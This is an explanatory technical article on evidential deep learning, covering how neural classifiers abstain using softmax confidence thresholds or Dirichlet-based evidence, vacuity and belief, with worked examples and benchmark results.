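# Evidential deep learning as a way for neural classifiers to answer "I do not know"

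## Classifiers that can decline to answer

Evidential deep learning trains a neural network classifier to output both a label and a measure of how much support the network found for it. A classifier sorts inputs such as images, recordings or passages of text into a fixed set of classes. Most classifiers return a probability for each class. An evidential classifier returns a non-negative number for each class, called the evidence for that class, and training aims to keep all these numbers near zero when the network cannot explain the input. A user can then read a low total as "I do not know" and pass the input to a person. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018) introduced the method in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. It is still in use, and *probly* (2026), a software library for machine learning with uncertainty estimates, includes their loss function and uncertainty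 measure.

### From scores to a label

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. It might have learned from MNIST, a standard collection of small digit images with their correct labels. An image enters as a grid of brightness values, and the layers of the network turn the grid into a list of numbers, the features $h$. The last layer multiplies the features by a table of learned weights $W$ and adds an offset $b$ for each class:

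$$z = Wh + b$$

The result $z$ holds one raw score, called a logit, for each class, so a digit classifier has ten. Logits can be positive or negative and have no fixed scale, so a logit of 5 means little without the other nine. The label is the class with the largest logit. If the digit 4 scores 5.1, the digit 9 scores 4.8 and every other digit scores below 1, the classifier answers 4. Most networks also pass the logits through a softmax, a function that turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. This keeps their order, so it does not change the label.

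If the network is given a photograph of a cat, shrunk to the right size, it still computes ten logits and classifies the cat as the digit with the largest one, perhaps a 3 or an 8. The softmax cannot reject all ten digits, because their probabilities must add up to one, so lowering the probability of one digit raises that of at least one other. An eleventh class for "anything else" would have to be learned from examples, and Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, note that no training set contains an example of every imaginable situation.

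### Abstention and how to score it

A classifier abstains when it returns no label for an input. This is also called a reject option or selective classification. The idea is much older than deep learning, and Hendrickx and colleagues trace it to work by Chow and by Hellman, both in 1970. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) describes a selective classifier as a pair of functions: an ordinary classifier $f$, and a function $g$ that maps an input $x$ to 1 or 0. The user gets the label $f(x)$ when $g(x) = 1$ and "don't know" when $g(x) = 0$.

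In practice, $g$ is nearly always a threshold on a confidence score. How well abstention works then depends on how well the score ranks inputs by the classifier's chance of being right, as *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes in setting out the same framework. The score doesn't have to be an accurate probability, as long as the inputs the classifier is most likely to get wrong score lowest.

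Two numbers describe the outcome. Coverage is the share of inputs that the classifier answers. Selective risk is its average loss on those inputs, which for plain right-or-wrong scoring is the error rate among the answers it gives. In symbols, with $\ell$ for the loss and $E$ here for an average over inputs,

$$\text{coverage} = E[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{E[g(x)]}$$

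where $y$ is the correct label. Suppose a digit classifier receives 100 images and would get 88 right if it had to answer them all. It abstains on the 20 images with the lowest confidence scores, with this result:

| | Right label | Wrong label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Withheld | 12 | 8 | 20 |

Coverage is 80%. Selective risk is 4/80, or 5%, compared with an error rate of 12% without abstention. However, someone now has to read by hand the 12 images in the bottom row that the classifier had right. Withholding 20 images at random would have left the error rate at about 12%, so the drop to 5% is entirely due to using the score to choose which images to withhold.

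Selective risk and coverage need to be read together, because a classifier can reach a very low selective risk by answering only the few easiest images, and full coverage by never abstaining. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their network classified 93.54% of the validation images correctly, and they set a threshold on its softmax confidence, the largest of its class probabilities. When they asked for an error rate of at most 1%, the network answered 78.56% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. When they allowed 5%, coverage rose to 95.96%. Their procedure guarantees the chosen error rate with 99.9% probability, but only for new inputs drawn from the same source as the images used to set the threshold, which excludes cases such as a picture of a cat given to a digit classifier.

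Comparing two scores at a single threshold can be misleading, since another threshold might reverse the result. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which needs no threshold. It is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Here the positive cases are the classifier's mistakes and the score is its uncertainty. The 100 images above contain 12 mistakes and 88 correct labels, which makes 1,056 pairs. In 608 of them, the classifier declined to answer on the mistake and answered on the correct one, so the score ranks the pair correctly. In 48 it did the opposite. In the other 400, both images fall on the same side of the threshold, and the table does not show their order. The AUROC could therefore lie anywhere from 0.58 to 0.95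 with the same coverage and selective risk.

The positive cases may also be inputs unlike the training data, such as letters given to a digit classifier, with ordinary inputs as the negative cases. A score that does well on this test can still be poor at finding misclassified digits, so an AUROC is of little use unless we know which cases counted as positive.

### Two reasons for not knowing

A digit classifier might be shown a handwritten figure whose top almost closes. With an open top it would be a 4 and with a closed one a 9, and two careful readers might disagree about it. Abstaining seems right here, and it also seems right if the classifier is shown the letter K. But the training data contains many figures like the first, some labelled 4 and some labelled 9, and nothing like the K.

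The first image is an ambiguous input: it is of a familiar kind but fits more than one class, and its label would stay uncertain however much data the network had. The K is an unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, input. Hendrickx and colleagues call abstaining on the first kind of input ambiguity rejection and abstaining on the second novelty rejection. Their "ambiguity" also includes errors by a model too simple for its task, such as one that draws a straight boundary between classes separated by a curve. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) limits ambiguity rejection to regions where the label itself is ambiguous, the sense that fits the 4-or-9 figure.

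The classifier should abstain on both the ambiguous figure and the K, but it is useful to distinguish them, mainly because the remedies differ. More training examples of 4s and 9s will not settle which digit the writer meant, but the rest of the telephone number might. For the K, it makes sense to add letters to the training data or send the image to a system that reads letters. The classifier can also usefully report that the ambiguous figure is a 4 or a 9 and certainly not a 7. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) describes classifiers that return one label when the case is clear, several when classes overlap, and an empty set when there is too little support for any.

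The division is not always clear. A digit classifier is not trained on letters, but an image of a capital O may match a zero pixel for pixel, and then no score computed from the image can flag it as unfamiliar.

Most of the literature describes the two cases with two terms from the study of probability. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance, and epistemic uncertainty comes from the learner's lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate them with a coin and a word. Nobody can predict whether a fair coin will land heads or tails, and studying the coin further will not help. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. On this reading, the 4-or-9 figure carries aleatoric uncertainty and the K carries epistemic uncertainty. *A Comprehensive Survey on Evidential Deep Learning and Its Applications* (Gao,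 Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes the same distinction, with the similar shapes of 0 and 6 as its aleatoric example.

A single probability cannot distinguish evenly balanced evidence from a lack of evidence. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with a coin about which nothing is known, so that every bias is equally likely. The probability of heads is one half for both. Denœux (2026), in *Evidential Machine Learning*, similarly criticizes probabilistic classifiers for not distinguishing an input where classes overlap from an input far from all the data. Evidential methods are meant to give different outputs in these two cases, even when the class probabilities are the same.

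The terms are less clear than the examples suggest. Whether uncertainty is aleatoric depends on what the learner may observe. A tablet that records the order of the pen strokes might separate 4s from 9s that look identical on paper, so this extra data could remove uncertainty that more images could not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman accept this and treat both kinds of uncertainty as relative to the setting of the problem. Researchers also disagree about what epistemic uncertainty is. *Position* (2025), a critical review of these concepts, considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving an outcome a probability of 0 and the other a probability of 1. Epistemic uncertainty is at its highest here if it means disagreement among the remaining models, but close to zero if it shrinks as models are ruled out.

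Even the link between unfamiliar inputs and epistemic uncertainty is disputed. In 2017 Kendall and Gal wrote that epistemic uncertainty rises as inputs get further from the training data, while aleatoric uncertainty does not. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) lists that statement as misleading because a model's uncertainty depends on its own beliefs, which need not match the process that produced the data. The objection seems sound, and it favours starting from the inputs. An experimenter can measure how a classifier responds to ambiguous digits and unfamiliar letters, and then interpret the results as aleatoric or epistemic uncertainty.

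### Origins in the theory of evidence

The idea of representing ignorance with its own number is decades older than neural classifiers of this kind. Shafer traces the modern theory to the statistician Arthur Dempster's work in the 1960s. In *A Mathematical Theory of Evidence turns 40*, Shafer (2016) recalls how his 1976 book launched what became known as Dempster–Shafer theory. Ordinary probability divides one unit of belief among single outcomes, while Dempster–Shafer theory lets part of that unit rest on a set of outcomes. A digit classifier could therefore assign some belief to "4 or 9" without splitting it between them, and express ignorance by leaving the rest on the full set of ten digits. Around 2000, Jøsang's *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* used elements of this theory in subjective logic, a calculus for opinions that include an explicit amount of uncertainty. In an article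 from the University of Oslo, Jøsang remarks that intelligence analysts often ought to answer "we don't know", but that their traditional tools require a definite probability.

In 2018, Sensoy and colleagues applied subjective logic to deep networks. They asked whether a network trained on handwritten digits could "simply say 'I do not know'" when shown a picture of a cat, and they treated an output with zero evidence as a refusal to predict. Their version of subjective logic allows belief only on single classes and on the whole set of classes, so it cannot assign belief to "4 or 9" as a unit. Denœux had already published a neural network based on Dempster–Shafer theory in 2000. His network stores typical examples, or prototypes, and is built so that each prototype contributes less evidence the further an input lies from it. The 2018 network has no such mechanism and must learn during training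 when to withhold evidence.

*Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes what researchers expect of a trained evidential classifier: high evidence for the correct class, low evidence for the others, and high vacuity (the share of belief given to no class in particular) on unseen kinds of input. Hendrickx and colleagues give a general reason to doubt the last item. They count standard neural networks among the models that learn which label goes with an input but not how common such inputs were in training, and they say such models can support ambiguity rejection but not novelty rejection. The 2018 digit network had a new output layer and a new loss function, but it too learned only from labelled digits and met no letters until the test. It is not obvious that its total evidence should fall when it is shown the K. It is also unclear what should happen to the total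 for the 4-or-9 figure, where the network has plenty of evidence but the evidence conflicts. These cases raise the question of whether low total evidence is a sound signal for abstaining.

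## Abstaining by a threshold on softmax confidence

An ordinary classifier can abstain by withholding its label when its softmax confidence falls below a threshold. This rule needs no special training or new output layer. Researchers proposed evidential deep learning as a replacement, but they still use the threshold rule as the standard comparison for new ways of abstaining.

### The formula, the loss and the rule

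For a network with $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the softmax probability of class $k$ is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

For logits of (2, 0, 0), the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.39, so the probabilities are about (0.79, 0.11, 0.11).

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For an input whose correct label is $y$, this is

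$$L = -\log p_y$$

The loss is near zero when the correct class has a probability close to one, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. With the probabilities above, the loss is 0.24 if the first class is correct and 2.24 if the second is. Over many examples, the average loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often each label occurs. If six in ten figures of a certain shape are labeled 4 and the rest 9, the best output for that shape is 0.6 for 4 and 0.4 for 9.

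Under the abstention rule, the classifier answers only if $\max_k p_k \geq \tau$. The user sets $\tau$ with labelled inputs kept out of training, to reach a chosen coverage or error rate. If the probabilities are correct, the chance that the label is wrong is one minus the largest probability. The classifier then abstains on exactly the inputs with the highest chance of error, and no other score can do better. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) trace this result to Chow (1970). However, trained networks only approximate the correct probabilities, and the loss does not directly constrain the output for kinds of input that never occur in training.

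### What softmax discards

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies every exponential by $e^c$, and this factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{z_k + c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{z_k}}{e^c \sum_j e^{z_j}} = p_k$$

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so logits of (12, 10, 10) and (2, 0, 0) both give probabilities of (0.79, 0.11, 0.11). If a logit measured the amount of support for a class, the first list would describe an input with plenty of support for all three classes, and the second an input with a little support for one. The cross-entropy loss is also the same for both lists, so training does not directly push the network to give familiar inputs higher logits overall than unfamiliar ones. Sensoy and colleagues made a similar criticism in 2018, that softmax output is useful only for comparing the classes with one another.

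Keeping only the largest probability discards more information. Suppose the ambiguous figure from the previous section has logits of 5.1 for the digit 4, 4.8 for the digit 9 and 0 for the other eight. Its softmax probabilities are 0.56 for 4, 0.41 for 9 and almost nothing for the rest. If the letter K produces a logit of 2.43 for one digit and 0 for the other nine, its largest probability is also 0.56, with about 0.05 for each remaining digit. A threshold on softmax confidence therefore accepts both images or rejects both, although one closely resembles two digits and the other resembles none. The full list of probabilities would distinguish these two images, but it can't distinguish the ambiguous figure from an unfamiliar image with logits of 0.3 for 4, 0 for 9 and −4.8 for the other eight, because their probabilities are exactly the same.

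*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) describes the same loss of information one layer earlier, in the features from which the network computes its logits. In one of the paper's image classifiers, which has 768 features, softmax confidence around any given input responds to small changes along one direction in feature space and hardly at all to small changes at right angles to it.

The level of the logits, which softmax discards, is not necessarily a usable measure of support. The largest raw logit retains that level and is easy to test as an alternative to softmax confidence. Cattelan and Silva tried it on 84 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found no appreciable improvement over softmax confidence on any of them. This makes sense because cross-entropy does not constrain the level, which would measure support only if the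 training made it do so.

### High confidence far from the training data

Low confidence on unfamiliar inputs would make the threshold work for them too, but there is a mathematical reason not to expect it. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function of the input plus a constant. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) sets out what happens when we multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $t$. Beyond some value of $t$ the input stays in a single region, where

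$$z(tx) = t\,Vx + a$$

for a fixed matrix $V$ and a fixed vector $a$. The gap between the two largest logits then grows in proportion to $t$, unless the two happen to have equal slopes. With two classes, a gap of 1 gives a softmax confidence of 0.73, and a gap of 10 gives 0.99995. The input has moved ever further from the training data, and the confidence has approached one.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that scaling up an input to a ReLU network almost always pushes the softmax confidence towards 1. This is less of a problem for images, because pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, and *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) points out that confidence cannot become arbitrarily high when inputs have such limits. Hein and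 colleagues also kept the softmax and trained image networks to have low confidence away from the data, with little loss of accuracy. Standard networks don't have this training, so experiments are needed to find out how confident they are on unfamiliar images.

### Misleading values, useful rankings

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made softmax confidence the standard baseline with their experiments in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They trained ordinary classifiers for images, text and speech and recorded the largest softmax probability for each test input. One set of tests measured how well this probability separated correct predictions from incorrect ones, and the other measured how well it separated ordinary test inputs from unfamiliar ones. The table gives some of their results, with the mean softmax confidence on the inputs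 for which the classifier should abstain.

| Inputs to withhold | AUROC | Mean confidence on them |
|---|---|---|
| Misread digits (MNIST) | 0.97 | 86% |
| Misclassified photographs, 10 classes (CIFAR-10) | 0.93 | 80% |
| Misclassified photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | 0.87 | 66% |
| Misjudged film reviews (IMDB) | 0.82 | 74% |
| Photographs of scenes, given to the CIFAR-10 classifier | 0.95 | 72% |
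| Printed characters, given to the digit classifier | 0.85 | 92% |
| Random noise, given to the digit classifier | 0.90 | 91% |
| Weblog text, given to a grammatical tagger trained on newswire | 0.61 | 93% |

The two columns are consistent because the AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence scores. The digit classifier was on average 91% confident about random noise, but its confidence was higher for a real digit than for noise 90% of the time. A strict enough threshold would therefore reject much of the noise, while a threshold of 80%, which sounds cautious, might accept most of it. Hendrycks and Gimpel concluded that softmax probabilities are misleading when read as confidence in isolation, but often good enough for detecting errors and abnormal inputs.

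The noise figure is better evidence for the first half of that conclusion than the 86% on misread digits. Even a classifier with perfectly accurate probabilities would mislabel one in ten of the inputs to which it assigned 90% confidence, so some confident mistakes on digits are expected. That does not explain high confidence on random noise, where every digit label is wrong.

The rankings were also less reliable in some tests. Weblog text was hard to tell from newswire, which the paper attributes to their similarity. In another test, a network that identified speech sounds had an error rate of 29.7% on clean recordings and 30.4% on noisy ones. Across eight kinds of background noise and a set of Chinese recordings, softmax confidence detected the unfamiliar speech with an average AUROC of 0.80. An extra module, trained to tell clean recordings from artificially distorted ones, reached 0.97.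 The noise had barely affected the network's accuracy, so softmax confidence had little to detect. If the purpose of abstaining is to avoid errors, a classifier has no obvious reason to abstain on inputs that are unfamiliar but no harder to label.

### Repairing a poor ranking

Some later networks are accurate, but their confidence scores are poor at ranking mistakes below correct answers. Cattelan and Silva examined 84 classifiers, including a large network called EfficientNet-V2-XL. With softmax confidence, its error rate never fell below 5% at any coverage. At low coverage, abstaining more often raised the error rate.

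They repaired it without retraining. Their method subtracts the mean $\bar z$ from the logits, divides by a measure of their overall size, and uses the largest result as the confidence score:

$$\max_k \frac{z_k - \bar z}{\lVert z - \bar z \rVert_p}, \qquad \lVert v \rVert_p = \Big(\sum_k |v_k|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

The adjustment keeps the order of the logits, so the predicted labels stay the same. The only parameter to choose is $p$, and fewer than 500 labelled images were enough to choose it well. With the adjustment, EfficientNet-V2-XL could answer 55.3% of the images with an error rate of 2%. Of the 84 classifiers, 58 improved noticeably with this kind of adjustment. For the other 26, no adjustment tested did better than plain softmax confidence.

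The repair works by discarding more information. Logits of (2, 0, 0), (12, 10, 10) and (4, 0, 0) all get the same score (0.82 with $p = 2$), although softmax confidence is 0.79 for the first two and 0.96 for the third. The score still depends on the pattern of the logits, so (2, 2, 0), where two classes tie, scores 0.41. For catching errors on familiar inputs, then, the relative sizes of the logits seem to matter more than their absolute sizes.

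Cattelan and Silva found that classifiers with very high softmax confidence tended to be better at ranking their correct answers above their mistakes. This was unexpected, because critics of softmax usually object to overconfidence, and Sensoy and colleagues blamed the exponential for inflating the probability of the predicted class. The poor rankings came from underconfident classifiers, in some cases because they gave too much probability to classes that were plainly wrong. Cattelan and Silva suspect that the cause is training methods that soften the labels, for example by labeling a picture of a dog as 90% dog and 10% everything else, but they had not established this.

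### How strong the baseline is now

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) compared 18 methods of abstaining on 44 collections of images and tabular data. None was evidential, but several trained the network to abstain, by adding an abstention class or a separate output that decides whether to answer. The two methods with the lowest average error rates were plain softmax confidence and softmax confidence averaged over an ensemble of ten separately trained networks. On problems with more than two classes, the plain version made 20% as many errors as always guessing the most common class when it aimed to answer 99% of inputs, and 13% as many when it aimed to answer 70%. The ensemble's figures were 18% and 12%. Statistical tests showed no clear winner, with between 8 and 14 methods indistinguishable at the top, depending on the share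 of inputs they aimed to answer. The benchmark therefore gives little reason to use a more elaborate method, although it doesn't prove that softmax confidence is best.

The same benchmark found two weaknesses that softmax confidence shares with most of the other methods. When one of two classes was rare, nearly all the methods abstained disproportionately often on inputs from that class. At a target coverage of 70%, 11 of the 18 methods cut the rare class's share of the answered inputs to less than half its share of the data. Pugnana and colleagues also gave the image classifiers pictures made of random pixels, and no method rejected all of them on every dataset. The best method, an ensemble that abstains when its output is too spread out, answered 22% of them on average.

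More recent results show the same contrast between errors and unfamiliar inputs. In the 2026 ImageNet benchmark from *probly*, accuracy on answered images, averaged over all abstention rates, was 0.927 for a single ordinary network. An ensemble of ten networks raised it only slightly, to 0.935, and took ten times the training. For detecting photographs of textures and of plants and animals from outside the ImageNet classes, the single network had an AUROC of 0.779, against 0.828 for the best method, which uses the range of probabilities across ten networks.

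Shin and Kim tested how well 20 scores detect misclassified images among altered and unusual ImageNet pictures. Softmax confidence came second or third on each of the three networks for which they give full results. Their own score, which adds a measure of how typical the features are of the predicted class, raised the AUROC from 0.832 to 0.841 on the weakest of these networks and only from 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the strongest. On the strongest, a score based only on distance to the nearest training examples, which researchers had developed to detect unfamiliar inputs, was no better than guessing at catching errors, with an AUROC of 0.49.

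More accurate probabilities do not necessarily help either. Temperature scaling, a common correction, divides all logits by one number so that labels with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) found on three networks that this made the probabilities more accurate but hardly improved abstention, because it left the ranking of inputs by confidence almost unchanged. Ensembles of five networks did improve the ranking. Temperature scaling can help more when a classifier ranks inputs very badly, as it did for EfficientNet-V2-XL, especially if the user chooses the temperature to improve the ranking.

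The larger practical risk is that the inputs change after the user has set the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot found that abstention worked less well the more test images differed from the training data. *Data-Quality-Aware Fundus Classification with Anatomy-Guided Glaucoma Assessment and Cross-Dataset Evaluation* (2026) reports results for a classifier of retinal photographs with a softmax threshold chosen for 95% accuracy. On test images from the original sources, the classifier answered 88% of the images, and 94.7% of those answers were correct. On two other collections of eye images, it answered 67% and 59%, and only 85.0% and 66.5% of those answers were correct.

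## From network output to evidence, belief and uncertainty

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. An evidential classifier replaces softmax with a calculation that depends on that level, and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The calculation needs only a simple function, additions and divisions, so the network still processes each input once.

### One forward pass

The last layer produces $K$ logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, one per class, as in an ordinary classifier. An activation function then turns each logit into a non-negative number, the evidence $e_k$ for that class. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* lists three common choices:

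$$\text{ReLU: } \max(0, z_k) \qquad \text{softplus: } \log(1 + \exp z_k) \qquad \text{exponential: } \exp z_k$$

Everything else follows from the evidence. Adding 1 to each $e_k$ gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, explained below, and the sum of these parameters is the strength $S$:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad E = \sum_{k=1}^{K} e_k, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k = E + K$$

Dividing by the strength gives the belief $b_k$ in each class, the vacuity $u$ and the expected probability $\hat p_k$:

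$$b_k = \frac{e_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}$$

The label is the class with the most evidence, which is also the class with the largest logit unless ReLU has set every logit to zero.

Softmax gives the same probabilities, (0.79, 0.11, 0.11), for logits of (2, 0, 0) and (12, 10, 10), but the evidential outputs differ. With ReLU, the evidence for the first logits is (2, 0, 0), so $S$ is 5, vacuity is 0.6 and the expected probabilities are (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). For the second, $S$ is 35, vacuity is 0.09 and the expected probabilities are (0.37, 0.31, 0.31).

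The activation strongly affects these numbers. For logits of (3, 0, −1), vacuity is 0.50 with ReLU, 0.43 with softplus and 0.12 with the exponential. A vacuity of 0.4 therefore has no fixed meaning across networks, although this is not a fair comparison of three classifiers, because networks trained with different activations would produce different logits. Of the three, only ReLU can output exactly zero, so Sensoy and colleagues, who used it in 2018, could treat a vacuity of exactly 1 as a refusal to answer. With softplus or the exponential, vacuity stays below 1, so the user has to choose a threshold.

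According to Gao and colleagues, most recent work prefers softplus or the exponential, mainly because ReLU can stop a network from learning from some training examples. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, choose softplus for a different reason. ReLU erases all differences among negative logits, and the exponential exaggerates differences among large ones so much that the probabilities are close to one for a single class and zero for the rest. Softplus avoids both problems because it never goes completely flat and grows more slowly than the exponential for large logits.

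### Belief in the whole set of classes

The beliefs and the vacuity always add up to one:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K} b_k + u = \frac{E}{S} + \frac{K}{S} = \frac{E + K}{E + K} = 1$$

The beliefs in individual classes and the vacuity divide the one unit of belief from the theory of evidence, and vacuity is the share assigned to the whole set of classes. For a digit classifier, that share supports only the claim that one of the ten digits is correct, which the theory assumes from the start, so it rules out no digit. A vacuity of 1 thus expresses "I do not know".

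This also separates a lack of belief from disbelief. If a digit classifier finds no evidence at all, its belief that the digit is 7 is zero, but so is its belief that the digit is not 7. All of its belief is uncommitted and could still turn out to support 7. In an evidential classifier, the support for class $k$ ranges from $b_k$, the belief already committed to it, to $b_k + u$, which is called its plausibility in Dempster–Shafer theory. With no evidence, this range is 0 to 1 for every class.

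Sensoy and colleagues work through an example with ten classes. At first every belief is zero, so vacuity is 1. After some training, the belief in the first class is 0.8 and the other nine beliefs are still zero, which leaves a vacuity of 0.2. The rest can be found by working backwards. Since $u = K/S$, the strength is $10/0.2 = 50$. The evidence for the first class is $50 \times 0.8 = 40$, and the Dirichlet parameters are 41 for the first class and 1 for each of the others. The expected probability of the first class is $41/50 = 0.82$, slightly more than the belief in it, and each other class has an expected probability of 0.02 despite having no evidence. The extra 0.02 comes from the vacuity, which the formula for expected probability divides equally among the classes:

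$$\hat p_k = b_k + \frac{u}{K}$$

The assumption that one of the ten classes is correct matters for unfamiliar inputs. If the classifier is shown the letter K and produces no evidence, its output means "this could be any digit". The right answer would be "this is not a digit", but the list of beliefs has no place for it. The difference may not matter for abstaining, since the user sends the image to a person either way. But the user cannot tell from a vacuity of 1 whether the image was an unreadable digit or not a digit at all.

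### A distribution over possible softmax outputs

A softmax classifier returns one list of class probabilities. An evidential classifier returns a Dirichlet distribution, which assigns a density to every possible list. Sensoy and colleagues compare it to a factory that produces softmax outputs. For a list $p = (p_1, \dots, p_K)$ of non-negative numbers that add up to one, the density is

$$D(p \mid \alpha) = \frac{1}{B(\alpha)} \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}, \qquad B(\alpha) = \frac{\prod_{k} \Gamma(\alpha_k)}{\Gamma(S)}$$

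Here $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that are not whole, with $\Gamma(n) = (n-1)!$ for whole numbers. The factor $B(\alpha)$ only makes the total probability equal one. The product determines the shape, and the exponent of each $p_k$ is the evidence $e_k$.

With three classes, we can draw every list of probabilities as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With no evidence, all the exponents are zero and the density is the same everywhere, so (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) is as likely as the centre. Evidence of (40, 0, 0) makes the density proportional to $p_1^{40}$, which concentrates it near the first corner. Evidence of (49, 49, 49) makes it proportional to $(p_1 p_2 p_3)^{49}$, which has a narrow peak at the centre.

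The average of $p_k$ over this distribution is $\alpha_k/S$, hence the name "expected probability". Its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(p_k) = \frac{\hat p_k (1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}$$

so for the same expected probabilities, more evidence means a narrower distribution. Because these formulas are exact, the classifier never has to draw random lists to find the average or the spread. The table applies them to four outputs of a three-class network. The last column gives the standard deviation of $p_1$, the square root of its variance.

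| Evidence | Strength $S$ | Vacuity $u$ | Expected probabilities | Spread of $p_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 1.00 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.24 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 5 | 0.60 | (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) | 0.20 |
| (40, 0, 0) | 43 | 0.07 | (0.95, 0.02, 0.02) | 0.03 |
| (49, 49, 49) | 150 | 0.02 | (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) | 0.04 |

Evidence of (0, 0, 0) and (49, 49, 49) gives the same expected probabilities, but vacuity is 1 for the first and 0.02 for the second. The first is like the unknown coin and the second is like the coin known to be fair, except that there are three possible outcomes instead of two.

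Low vacuity does not mean that the label is likely to be right. With evidence of (49, 49, 49), each label has a one-in-three chance of being correct, yet a classifier that abstains only on high vacuity would answer. It would abstain first on (2, 0, 0), even though the best class there has an expected probability of 0.60. To detect balanced evidence, a classifier needs either the expected probabilities or dissonance, a separate measure of conflict.

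If all the evidence is for one class, vacuity and expected probability carry the same information. The belief in that class is then $1 - u$, so its expected probability is

$$\hat p_{\max} = 1 - u\,\frac{K-1}{K}$$

and ranking inputs by either number gives the same order. With evidence for several classes, the largest expected probability is lower than this. High vacuity therefore always limits how confident the expected probabilities can be, which is not true of the level of the logits in a softmax classifier.

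Trained networks can come close to this special case. Chen and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with the original evidential loss. On test images, its average evidence was 283 for the correct class and 1.7 for the other nine classes together. They also used the original method to separate CIFAR-10 photographs from six collections of unfamiliar images, once by vacuity and once by the largest expected probability. The two detection scores never differed by more than 0.02 out of 100. In practice, vacuity may add little information beyond the same network's expected probabilities.

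### The "+1" and the uniform prior

Without the 1 added to each $e_k$, there would be no vacuity. Hayta, Laus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* that with the exponential activation and $\alpha_k = e_k$, the expected probabilities are exactly those of softmax. Without the 1, the beliefs $e_k/S$ would add up to one, leaving no belief for the whole set of classes. The ratio $K/S$ would still measure how spread out the Dirichlet distribution is, but it would no longer be a share of belief and could exceed one. For three logits of −1, it would be about 2.7.

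Bayesian statistics provides a reason for adding 1. Suppose a bag contains counters in three colours in unknown proportions, and we start by treating every list of proportions as equally likely. This starting point, or prior, is the Dirichlet distribution with parameters (1, 1, 1). Each time we draw a counter and put it back, Bayes' rule adds 1 to the parameter for its colour. After we draw 40 red counters and no others, the parameters are (41, 1, 1), the same as for evidence of (40, 0, 0). Gao and colleagues therefore say that $e_k$ can be read as a number of observations, and that "observation" might be a clearer word than "evidence".

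The network, however, computes 40 from one image without counting anything. It uses weights it learned by reducing a loss, and it could just as well have computed 40.7. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls such numbers pseudo-counts. We can apply the Bayesian calculation once we have the evidence, but it doesn't ensure that the network produces the right amount.

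### Base rates and the weight of the prior

Adding 1 for every class is one case of a more general rule:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + W a_k, \qquad S = E + W, \qquad u = \frac{W}{S}, \qquad \hat p_k = b_k + a_k u$$

The base rate $a_k$ is the probability of class $k$ before the classifier has seen any evidence, and the base rates add up to one. The prior weight $W$ sets how much evidence it takes to outweigh them. $W$ is unrelated to the weights in the network's last layer. The original method uses equal base rates of $1/K$ and a prior weight of $K$, so $W a_k = 1$.

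Equal base rates are often unrealistic. *Noninformative Prior Weights for Dirichlet PDFs* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2022) gives the example of a patient who arrives at a hospital and may have a certain infection. With two equal base rates, a doctor with no evidence would put the chance of infection at 50%, although the share of infected people in the population is usually far lower. In another of the paper's examples, three classes each have a belief of 0.2, which leaves a vacuity of 0.4. With base rates of (0.75, 0.125, 0.125), the expected probabilities are (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), so the first class is the most probable only because its base rate is higher.

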